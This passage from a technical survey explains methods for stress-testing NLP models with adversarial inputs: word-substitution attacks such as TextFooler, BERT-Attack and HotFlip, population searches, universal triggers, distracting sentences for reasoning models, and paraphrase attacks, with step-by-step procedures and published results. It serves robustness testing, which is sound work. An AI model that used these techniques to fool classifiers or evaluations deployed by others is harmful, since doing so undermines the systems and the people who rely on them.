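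3. **Filter them.** The program keeps only substitutes with the same part of speech as the original word. It puts each one into the sentence and compares the sentences before and after with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Substitutes that change this vector too much drop out. Jin and colleagues describe this as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each version with the previous one, which would allow small shifts in meaning to add up.

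4. **Replace the word.** The program queries the model with each remaining substitute. If any of them flips the label, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the probability of the correct label most and goes on to the next word. The attack fails if the list of words runs out.

This example uses the negative review "A dull script wastes a fine cast and lovely music". The candidate words and all the numbers are invented.

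| Text sent to the model | Probability of "negative" (invented) |
|---|---|
| The original | 0.92 |
| "wastes" deleted | 0.40 |
| "dull" deleted | 0.66 |
| "fine" deleted | 0.95 |
| "wastes" becomes "misuses" | 0.80 |
| "wastes" becomes "squanders" | 0.71 |
| "squanders" kept, "dull" becomes "boring" | 0.77 |
| "squanders" kept, "dull" becomes "drab" | 0.46 |
| "squanders" kept, "dull" becomes "muted" | 0.38 |

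Deleting "wastes" flips the label to positive, so its importance is $(0.92-0.40)+(0.60-0.08)=1.04$. The importance of "dull" is 0.26. The importance of "fine" is $-0.03$, because the review looks even more negative without the praise.

The program starts with "wastes". It rejects the neighbour "rubbish", which is a noun here, for its part of speech, and "spends" because it changes the sentence too much. Neither "misuses" nor "squanders" flips the label, so the program keeps "squanders", which lowers the model's confidence in the original label more. For "dull", the program rejects "blunt" because it changes the sentence too much, and two of the other three candidates flip the label. The program chooses "drab" over "muted" because "drab" keeps the sentence closer to the original review, with a similarity score of, say, 0.93 against 0.88.

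The result is "A drab script squanders a fine cast and lovely music", which the model labels positive with a probability of 0.54, although a reader would still call it negative. The attack changed two of the ten words and used 16 queries: one for the original, ten for the deletions and five for the substitutes.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on 1,000 test examples sampled from each dataset. In the entailment tasks they edited only the hypothesis, and the lengths in the table are hypothesis lengths.

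| Task and dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, film review sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Sentiment, full film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Sentiment, Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topic (AG's News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
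| Entailment, SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| Entailment, MNLI (familiar genres) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

In an eight-word SNLI hypothesis, 18.5% is one or two words. Long reviews give the attacker more words to choose from, so a smaller share has to change, but 6.1% of an average IMDB review is still about 13 words. Networks without BERT's pretraining did worse, with the accuracy of a recurrent network on IMDB falling from 89.8% to 0.3%.

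In entailment tasks, the difficulty of an attack depends on which sentence it changes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, also ran TextFooler on the SNLI premises, which average 18 words. TextFooler changed a third of the words and left BERT with 20.8% accuracy, so premises were harder to attack than hypotheses.

A model's robustness can also differ between labels, which average accuracy doesn't show. On a dataset of real and fake news articles, the attack easily made BERT and the older networks label real articles as fake, but making them label fake articles as real was much harder. Accuracy therefore stayed higher on this dataset, at 19.3% for BERT.

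Most of the attack's success comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on the film review sentences and 59.2% on SNLI. The sentence similarity check affected the success rate less. Removing it lowered accuracy on the film review sentences from 11.5% to 6.2%, but made the altered texts less similar to the originals.

The 50 neighbours can include synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. In one SNLI sentence, TextFooler changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". Such errors make some successes invalid, so a tester has to check each altered text before counting it as a success.

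### Genetic and swarm search

Alzantot and colleagues used a search that keeps many candidate texts at once. It begins with 60 copies of the input, each with one word replaced. To replace a word, the program takes up to eight near neighbours from synonym-aware embeddings, keeps the four that a language model scores as most natural in context, and chooses the one that most raises the probability of the target wrong label.

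The 60 texts then go through up to 20 generations. In each generation, the program keeps the best text unchanged and makes each of the others from two parents, favouring parents closer to the goal. It takes the word at each position from one parent at random, then replaces one more word in the child. Mixing parents can combine edits from separate texts and can undo an early replacement that turned out to be unhelpful.

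In 2018 the genetic attack succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews that a recurrent network had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Repeated greedy replacement without a population succeeded on 52%. On SNLI the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of examples against a simple network and changed 23% of the words. The SNLI goal was also harder, because the attack had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, and a change to "neutral" did not count as a success.

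*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses particle swarm search, which also keeps 60 texts. The search stores the best earlier version of each text and the best version found so far across all of them. At every step, a text may copy words from either stored version and may then receive a random replacement. Over time, copying from a text's own best version becomes less likely and copying from the shared best version becomes more likely, so the texts receive different edits at first and converge later.

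Zang and colleagues also compared search methods on BERT, using the same substitute words from the WordNet database for each. On IMDB, greedy search succeeded on 73.0% of reviews, genetic search on 92.9% and swarm search on 96.2%. The success rates were closer together on SNLI, at 52.7%, 56.0% and 62.6%, perhaps because a short hypothesis offers few combinations to search.

The source of the substitutes also affected the success rate. Zang and colleagues replaced WordNet with HowNet, a database that labels each sense of a word using a set of about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Words with the same labels can replace each other. On SNLI, HowNet provided about 13 substitutes per word, compared with about three from WordNet, and the success rate of swarm search rose from 62.6% to 78.9%. But some of these substitutes are not synonyms. Those for "pie" include "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn". Such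 replacements may be harmless in a film review but can change the answer in an entailment task.

Thorough searches take many queries. When Li and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB reviews, a genetic attack took 6,493 queries and 43 minutes per review, compared with 1,134 queries and 42 seconds for TextFooler. The genetic attack was also less successful, leaving BERT with 45.7% accuracy, although that figure comes from only 50 reviews and the two attacks have different constraints. In *Searching for a Search Method*, swarm search needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search on average, for a success rate only 1.2% higher.

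Beam search is therefore the better choice for most tests. A population search is worthwhile when the tester can run many queries and wants to know whether any adversarial example exists for a text on which a greedy attack failed. Each example it finds lowers the upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

### HotFlip's gradient estimate

A white-box attacker can use one gradient in place of thousands of queries. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for models that read text one character at a time. Such a model can represent the character at position $i$ as a list with one slot for each character of the alphabet. The slot of the actual character contains 1 and the others contain 0. Changing the character from $a$ to $b$ moves the 1 from slot $a$ to slot $b$. If $J$ is the model's loss, the effect of this flip is approximately

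$$J(x_{a\to b})-J(x)\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give all these derivatives, and so an estimate for every possible flip. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, testing each flip separately would take $200\times69=13{,}800$ queries.

The formula estimates the change in loss by assuming that the slope at the current text stays constant. A flip is a large step, so the estimate can be wrong. HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each flip and uses beam search to find several flips that work well together. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because the later characters in the word shift by one place.

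Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level network that sorted news articles into four topics. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it succeeded on more than 90% of articles, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto switched the label from world news to science and technology. Such changes affected people much less. The median accuracy of crowdworkers fell only from 87.5% on clean articles to 85.7% on altered ones.

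HotFlip also works on words. The estimate becomes $(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_i}J$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the old and new words and $\nabla_{e_i}J$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Unlike a small character change, a word swap can easily reverse the meaning, so Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attack change at most two words and required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. Under these constraints, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples from a sentiment test set, 2% of the sentences that the model had labelled correctly.

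Morris and colleagues' library includes a comparison of attacks on a single model, a recurrent sentiment network from 2020 with 77.3% clean accuracy. TextFooler reduced its accuracy to 2.2%, while the word version of HotFlip reduced it only to 64.6%. HotFlip was less effective even though it had access to the gradients and TextFooler did not, probably because HotFlip's constraints allowed far fewer changes. A weak result from a white-box attack is evidence that the model is robust only if the attack's constraints were at least as loose as those of the attacks it is compared with.

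Gradients reduce the number of queries needed for each text, but the search has to start again for every new text. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists this as one of HotFlip's main drawbacks, along with the number of passes that beam search requires.

### Substitutes from a masked language model

Synonym lists don't depend on context, so a list might offer "broke" as a substitute for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) use this example in *BAE* to argue for taking substitutes from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. BERT before fine-tuning is one such model.

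BAE hides a word, uses BERT to predict likely words for that position, and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. It can also insert a hidden position next to a word and fill it in. One version changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" by inserting words, and a BERT classifier labelled the result negative.

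Much of BAE's strength comes from inserting words. BERT classified film review sentences with 85.3% accuracy before any attack. Accuracy fell to 44.1% when BAE could only replace words, to 30.7% under TextFooler, and to 19.2% when BAE could replace and insert words at the same position. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacement alone was weak because the classifier had started from the same BERT model that proposed the words. Jin and colleagues measured 11.5% accuracy under TextFooler on the same dataset, not 30.7%, so success rates from separate papers are hard to compare.

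BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, uses BERT to suggest replacement words and gives it the whole text with nothing hidden. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. With "cat" visible, the suggestions tend to stay closer to its meaning. One run of BERT also gives suggestions for every position. The attack ranks words by the effect of masking them and then replaces them greedily, as TextFooler does. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for these words the attack combines the suggestions for each piece and keeps the most natural combinations.

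On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. It used 454 queries per review to TextFooler's 1,134 and changed 4.4% of the words to TextFooler's 6.1%. On SNLI hypotheses, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 7.4%, compared with 4.0% for TextFooler, but used 16 queries per text rather than 60. Li and colleagues think context helps less in very short texts and suggest combining their method with synonym lists for such texts.

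This approach is flawed because a word can fit the context and still have the wrong meaning. In "the food was good", BERT may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad". Li and colleagues remove antonyms with a dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks, and they concede that antonyms and unrelated words still get through.

### Searching over probabilities of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replace the search over words with a search over mixtures of tokens. At each position $i$, the attack keeps a probability $\pi_{i,j}$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary. It gives the model the corresponding average of the embeddings,

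$$e(\pi_i)=\sum_j \pi_{i,j}\,e(j).$$

If "good" has a probability of 0.99 and "bad" 0.01, the model receives a vector a hundredth of the way from the vector for "good" to the vector for "bad", even though no word has that vector. The probabilities can change smoothly, so the attacker can use gradient descent to adjust them.

The model would normally receive single tokens, and a mixture that fools it may not correspond to any text that does. The attack therefore adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and sharpens the result, so that most of the weight at each position tends to fall on one token. If $\Theta_{i,j}$ is the score of token $j$, $g_{i,j}$ the noise and $T$ a setting called the temperature, the noisy mixture is

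$$\tilde\pi_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j}+g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_v\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/T\big)}.$$

The lower the temperature, the closer the mixture comes to a single token. This technique is known as Gumbel-softmax. The attack then adjusts the scores to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi)\big]+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi),$$

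averaged over the noise. The term $\ell$ is zero once a wrong label leads the correct one by a set margin. $\mathrm{NLL}$ is large when a language model finds the text improbable, and $\rho$ grows as the text becomes less similar to the original $x$. The two weights $\lambda$ determine how much fluency and similarity count. Finally, the program draws actual texts from the probabilities until one fools the model or it reaches a limit.

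In these 2021 experiments, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 84.6% to 10.2% or less on MNLI. But the attack only penalizes violations of its constraints, so a large gain on the first term can outweigh a loss of similarity, whereas TextFooler rejects every text below its similarity threshold. The lower accuracies are therefore not purely the result of a better search.

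The attacker can also draw many texts from the same probabilities and try them on another model, which only has to return a label. Guo and colleagues report that this was at least as effective as earlier black-box attacks, most of which need the target model's output probabilities.

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the same technique to spelling. Models like BERT take pieces of words as input, so the attack can't use HotFlip's gradient for single characters. Instead, it splits an important word into pieces and searches for replacement pieces, penalizing differences in length or appearance.

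### Character noise

Researchers can test how a model handles typing errors without searching for the most harmful ones. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) altered every word in a sentence, using either natural errors or artificial ones such as hitting a neighbouring key. Translation models that read single characters were very sensitive to these errors. Because the errors are not chosen to fool the model, this kind of test estimates how much damage ordinary typing errors do, not the worst case.

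A model with a fixed list of words treats a misspelled word as unknown. A character-level model still calculates a vector for it, but that vector may be close to another word's. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' network, the nearest neighbour of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was "moral".

Pruthi and colleagues (2019) added a search. In the version that Morris and colleagues implemented, the program swaps neighbouring letters, inserts or deletes a letter, or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It skips short words, limits the number of altered words and chooses errors greedily by their effect on the model. On the recurrent network from the HotFlip comparison, these errors reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 59.0%. DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack that limits the number of character edits instead, reduced it to 23.5%.

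A spellchecker may undo many of these changes before the text reaches the model, a concern the TextAttack documentation mentions. A tester should therefore attack the whole system, including any spelling correction. Typing errors are a more realistic test than rare synonyms for a system that receives hurried customer messages.

### Choosing an attack

The query counts in the table are for BERT classifiers from 2019 and 2020. "Probabilities" means the model must return a probability or score for each label.

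| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Typical flaw | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Probabilities | 60 queries per text on SNLI, 1,134 on IMDB | Synonyms for the wrong sense | A first test, or comparison with published results |
| Genetic search | Probabilities | 613 queries on SNLI, 6,493 on IMDB | Slow on long texts | Texts that survived a greedy attack |
| Swarm search | Probabilities | About 6 times the queries of beam search | With HowNet, related words that are not synonyms | A tighter bound on worst-case accuracy when queries are cheap |
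| HotFlip | Weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass per edit for each text in the beam | Non-words, or very few examples under strict word constraints | Fast tests of one's own model, and examples for training |
| BERT-Attack | Probabilities | 16 queries on SNLI, 454 on IMDB | Antonyms and unrelated words that fit the context | Long texts and small query budgets |
| BAE | Probabilities | Up to 50 substitutes to test per position | Antonyms, and inserted words that add content | Testing the effect of added words |
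| Guo and colleagues | Weights and gradients, or only labels when reusing texts made for another model | Many gradient steps, then repeated sampling | Meaning may drift because the constraints are only penalties | A strong white-box test, or a target that returns only labels |
| Random character noise | Labels | One query per altered text | Says little about the worst case | Estimating the effect of ordinary typing errors |
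| Searched character errors | Probabilities | A query for each error tried | A spellchecker may remove them | Systems that receive unedited text |

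## Adding sentences and rewriting whole inputs

The attacks on words and characters edit a text in place. A tester can instead add a sentence and leave the original text unchanged, or replace the whole input with a paraphrase.

### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang decided against paraphrasing for their 2017 reading comprehension test because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Instead, they appended to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. One of their questions was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

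1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with a nearby word in embedding space. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26 types. For this question it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
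4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence. Three others then reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds one approved version at random and so needs no access to the model.

AddAny does not require the added text to make sense. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected score. For a ten-word question, one pass takes about 300 queries, and the search may make six passes and add new starting points halfway. It also needs the model's probabilities for different answers. AddCommon runs the same search but tries only the common words.

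The table shows average F1 scores, which give partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. The four models are the single-network and ensemble versions of two 2016 designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

| Addition | Four models | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested |

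Across all 16 models that Jia and Liang tested, AddSent lowered the average from 75.4 to 36.4, and no model scored above 47.

People also did worse under AddSent, but mostly because it counts the worst result from up to five versions of a question, and people occasionally make mistakes on any question. AddOneSent is therefore the better control, and people lost only 3.4 points on it. The wrong answers also suggest that people and models failed for different reasons. When the addition made a model fail, the model took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

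The very low scores under AddAny partly reflect quirks of individual models. Word sequences found for the BiDAF ensemble reduced its score to 2.7, but the Match-LSTM ensemble still scored 51.1 on them. AddSent's sentences transferred between models much better, which suggests that they exploit a weakness the models share.

Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. The sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" does not answer a question about where Tesla moved in 1880, but the models treat it like "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880", which would, because the two sentences share so many words. Overstability describes the cause of the error. The same result also fits the definition of oversensitivity if one compares only the passages before and after the sentence is added, since the correct answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. A tester who reports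 such a result should therefore say which comparison the label refers to.

The position of the added sentence matters too. Jia and Liang retrained a model on passages with a sentence added at the end, but it still failed when the added sentence came first.

### One trigger for many inputs

AddSent needs a new sentence for every question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a single short string, called a trigger, that misleads a model on almost any input. If $t$ is the trigger, $\tilde y$ the wrong answer the attacker wants and $\ell$ the loss for that answer, the search looks for

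$$\arg\min_t\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(\tilde y,f(t;x))\big],$$

where $t;x$ is the input with the trigger attached.

The search starts with a string such as "the the the" and attaches it to a batch of examples. It then uses HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over the batch, to predict which replacements for each word would lower the loss most. It tries these candidates with beam search, keeps the best string and moves on to the next batch. The search needs white-box access to a model, but the finished trigger can be used without it.

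On SNLI, adding the word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of another model, which was not used in the search for trigger words, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. A reader could take "nobody" as a clumsy negation, in which case "entailment" is no longer clearly the correct label. But adding "championship", which is not a negation, reduced the accuracy of all three models to below 1%.

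The triggers work because of a shortcut in the data. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI hypotheses by pointwise mutual information with each label,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)},$$

which is high when a word occurs with a label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" came first for contradiction. Words taken straight from this ranking, with no gradient search, worked almost as well. "TV" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%. Pairs labelled "contradiction" were much harder to flip, and their accuracy fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models follow the lexical overlap rule that HANS tests, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap in every pair.

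For reading comprehension, the trigger contains the answer the attacker wants. Wallace and colleagues put it at the start of every passage and counted a success only if the model gave exactly that answer. Triggers built using BiDAF made that model answer "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions and "january 2014" to 44.0% of "when" questions. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and leaving the other words unchanged raised the success rate on "where" questions to 49.2%, so much of the effect came from the surrounding words. When the question was just "where?", the trigger succeeded every time. This suggests that BiDAF selected a phrase of the right type and made little use of the rest of the question.

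A tester can learn something about a whole dataset from a trigger, but one such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which made a classifier label positive film reviews as negative, is easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that mislead classifiers and look natural to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still describes ungrammatical triggers as a shortcoming of earlier work and looks for natural ones for sentiment analysis.

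### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of AddSent to instructed models. They inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each of 100 school arithmetic problems. They used templates to vary whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it named someone connected to the people in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers.

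In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. With one way of prompting, the model answered $960 because it used the neighbour's ten months for Maria's soap.

OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was given a worked example that prompted it to write out its steps. It solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. On the altered problems, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentences were on the problem's topic and 80.7% when they were unrelated. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

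The model solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems. Like consistency on contrast sets, this measure gets stricter as the number of versions grows, and each problem had about 40 in the sample. Even a model with a 95% chance of solving each version would score only about 13%. The choice of problems may also exaggerate the drop, because Shi and colleagues kept only those that at least one prompting technique had solved in the original wording.

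Later tests control the additions more tightly. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates each problem from a graph of quantities, so a program can add quantities that the answer does not depend on. It finds that these irrelevant quantities affect both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) separates the effect of a distracting clause from the effect of added length. Qu and Gomes rebuilt an unreleased test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had reported performance drops of up to 65% after adding a clause that looks relevant but is not. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three such clauses for each problem template, a person selected one, and a program filled in the names and numbers. As a control, Qu and Gomes wrote neutral clauses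 of similar length with the same numbers.

Qu and Gomes then studied 346 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, was right with the neutral clause and wrong with the distracting one. They copied the model's internal state for the problem text from the neutral version into the distracting version. Copying at layers up to 22 of 80 restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had little effect. They conclude that the distracting clause corrupts the model's choice of operations before the model fills in the numbers.

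### Tests of reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so they might notice that a sentence is irrelevant. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for additions that mislead such models on any maths problem. Querying a reasoning model thousands of times is slow, so they first attacked DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length. GPT-4o wrote additions and revised them for up to 20 rounds, with feedback on whether the meaning had changed. The additions misled V3 on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved, and 114 of those 574 altered problems also misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

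Rajeev and colleagues checked the 114 successful attacks on R1 by hand and found that only 60% of the problems had kept their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 valid adversarial examples.

They then tested three all-purpose additions on 225 problems: advice to save money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. R1's baseline error rate was 1.5%, and it got 4.5% of the problems wrong with at least one of the three additions. However, three independent attempts, each with a 1.5% chance of error, would produce at least one error on 4.4% of problems. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence unless the baseline also allowed for repeated attempts, which the description leaves unclear. On its own, the question suggesting a wrong answer doubled R1's errors. The cat remark left them unchanged,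 although the abstract claims that it more than doubles a model's chance of error.

The evidence is stronger for longer and more relevant distractions. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 11 datasets. Adding an unrelated document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 70.8, and adding a text that a language model had written to resemble the question lowered it to 48.0. The loss depended heavily on the task. On competition maths, this second text lowered the score only from 87.7 to 83.2. On two datasets where the model has to combine facts from several documents, it lowered the score from 84.0 to 33.0 on one and from 87.3 to 37.4 on the other.

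A maths problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, but a question about documents also requires the model to select which text to rely on. Tests that use documents therefore need more careful checking. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped solve the problem, but this filter does not check whether a distractor supports a different answer.

Irrelevant information may hurt models more on arithmetic problems in languages other than English. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20% when school problems in Bangla contained two irrelevant pieces of information. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on Bangla problems with distractors. A small model without reasoning training lost more, falling from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset. The reasoning models used about five times as many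 tokens per problem as the standard models.

Testers can also use gradient search to fit a prefix to each problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*. Five added tokens lowered the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on school arithmetic from 77.3% to 61.4%. CODI, which reasons in vectors instead of written steps, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%. Written reasoning seems to offer some protection, but both models are very small. The large models in all these tests came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

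### Rewriting the whole input

Back-translation, which produced some of the PAWS pairs through German, is the simplest way to paraphrase whole sentences. Using several languages or several translations produces more candidates. For example, "The plot never quite comes together" might return as "The story doesn't really add up". The tester removes copies of the original and candidates that a similarity model scores as too different, then looks among the rest for one that changes the tested model's answer. The tester has little control over how the translation changes the sentence.

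*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to paraphrase a sentence into a chosen grammatical structure. The training data pairs sentences with their back-translations and includes the grammatical structure of each. Given a structure that begins with a subordinate clause, the network could turn "I left because the film was dull" into "Because the film was dull, I left". The tester requests several common structures for each input, then filters out paraphrases that share too few words with the original or score too low on similarity of meaning. The attack succeeds if any remaining paraphrase changes the tested model's answer from correct to wrong.

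Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used back-translation to find general rules. They scored each paraphrase $x'$ of a text $x$ by

$$S(x,x')=\min\!\left(1,\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the translation system assigns to an output. Dividing by the probability of getting the original back makes scores comparable between texts. From paraphrases that scored well and changed the model's answer, a program extracted small replacement rules, such as turning "What is" into "What's". It kept rules that preserved the meaning in nearly all the texts they applied to, and chose a small set that together caused many errors with little duplication. People then accepted or rejected each rule.

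A person can review one rule far more quickly than the hundreds of examples it produces, and the developer can see from the rule what to fix. But a rule applies only to texts that contain its pattern. Wallace and colleagues point out that a trigger, by contrast, can be added to any input.

A tester can ask a large language model for ten rewrites of a text that keep its meaning, have a second model reject those that change the correct answer, and try the rest on the model under test. The rewrites are usually fluent and can follow instructions about tone or structure, but the second model does not reliably detect changes in meaning. Rajeev and colleagues used such a check, and 40% of the successful attacks they examined had still changed the problem, even though the attack was only supposed to add text. Selecting the rewrites that change the model's answer makes this worse, because rewrites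 that change the correct answer are especially likely to change the model's answer too. Paraphrase benchmarks for prompted models face the same difficulty.

### Additions or rewrites

Adding a sentence leaves the original evidence in place, so the tester only has to show that the new sentence doesn't change the correct answer. Jia and Liang checked by hand 100 cases in which AddSent caused a model to answer wrongly, and found one in which the added sentence could count as an answer to the question. In a rewrite, any changed phrase might alter the meaning, so someone has to compare the two texts in full.

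How safe an addition is depends on the task. In strict logic, adding a sentence $s$ to a premise $p$ can never undo an entailment:

$$p\models h\;\Rightarrow\; p\land s\models h.$$

SNLI's looser definition of entailment does not guarantee that adding a sentence preserves the label. A reader may infer from "A man is holding a guitar case" that he has a guitar, but not if we add that the case is empty. An addition can also supply missing information and turn "neutral" into "entailment". In a sentiment task, any added opinion may change the overall sentiment.

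A sentence that seems irrelevant may change the problem, even in arithmetic. In one of Rajeev and colleagues' examples, Kim spends $25,000 on opening a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. With the added sentence "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments", the model answered $4,625. Kim would need that revenue if she set aside 20% of her profit each month and used the rest to recover the cost. The model may have misread the advice as a condition of the problem, as some readers might.

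Rewrites are closer than added sentences to what a deployed system receives. Users often ask one question in many different ways, but few passages end with a sentence like AddSent's remark about the NBC division of Central Park. A tester with little money for human checks will get more usable examples from added sentences, and can use them to find out whether a model relies on matching words instead of on the passage's meaning. A tester who wants to learn how ordinary rewording affects a system needs rewrites and enough readers to compare each one with its original.

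## Checking that an altered example keeps its correct answer

An altered example is valid if competent readers give it the answer the tester has recorded. Attack programs cannot check this. They use the original answer to score any altered example that meets their constraints, so if the alteration has changed the meaning, the program may record an error when the model is right.

### Why a search collects invalid examples

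As with paraphrases, edits that change the correct answer are the likeliest to change a good model's answer, so a search favours them. Suppose that a share $v$ of the edits that pass the constraints are valid. A valid edit changes the model's answer with probability $a$, and an invalid one with probability $b$. The invalid share of the successes is then

$$\frac{(1-v)\,b}{v\,a+(1-v)\,b}.$$

Suppose 90% of the edits are valid, 5% of the valid edits fool the model, and 80% of the invalid ones change its answer. Then 64% of the edits that change the model's answer are invalid. If only 1% of the valid edits fool a better model and the other rates stay the same, the figure rises to 90%. A tester therefore can't assume that the validity rate among successful edits measured on BERT holds for a model from 2026.

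In one film review, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. Morris and colleagues found this example among ten attacks they had picked at random. Most readers would probably also call the altered review negative.

The papers that introduced the attacks reported better results. Jin and colleagues described TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the class that people assign, and Alzantot and colleagues reported that people classified their altered texts correctly. But these human checks were small. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, list two judges for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, and 20 for the genetic attack. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks using automatic scores and human judgements. Most of the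 attacks fooled the classifiers, but the altered text was often unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label.

### How far success falls under stricter constraints

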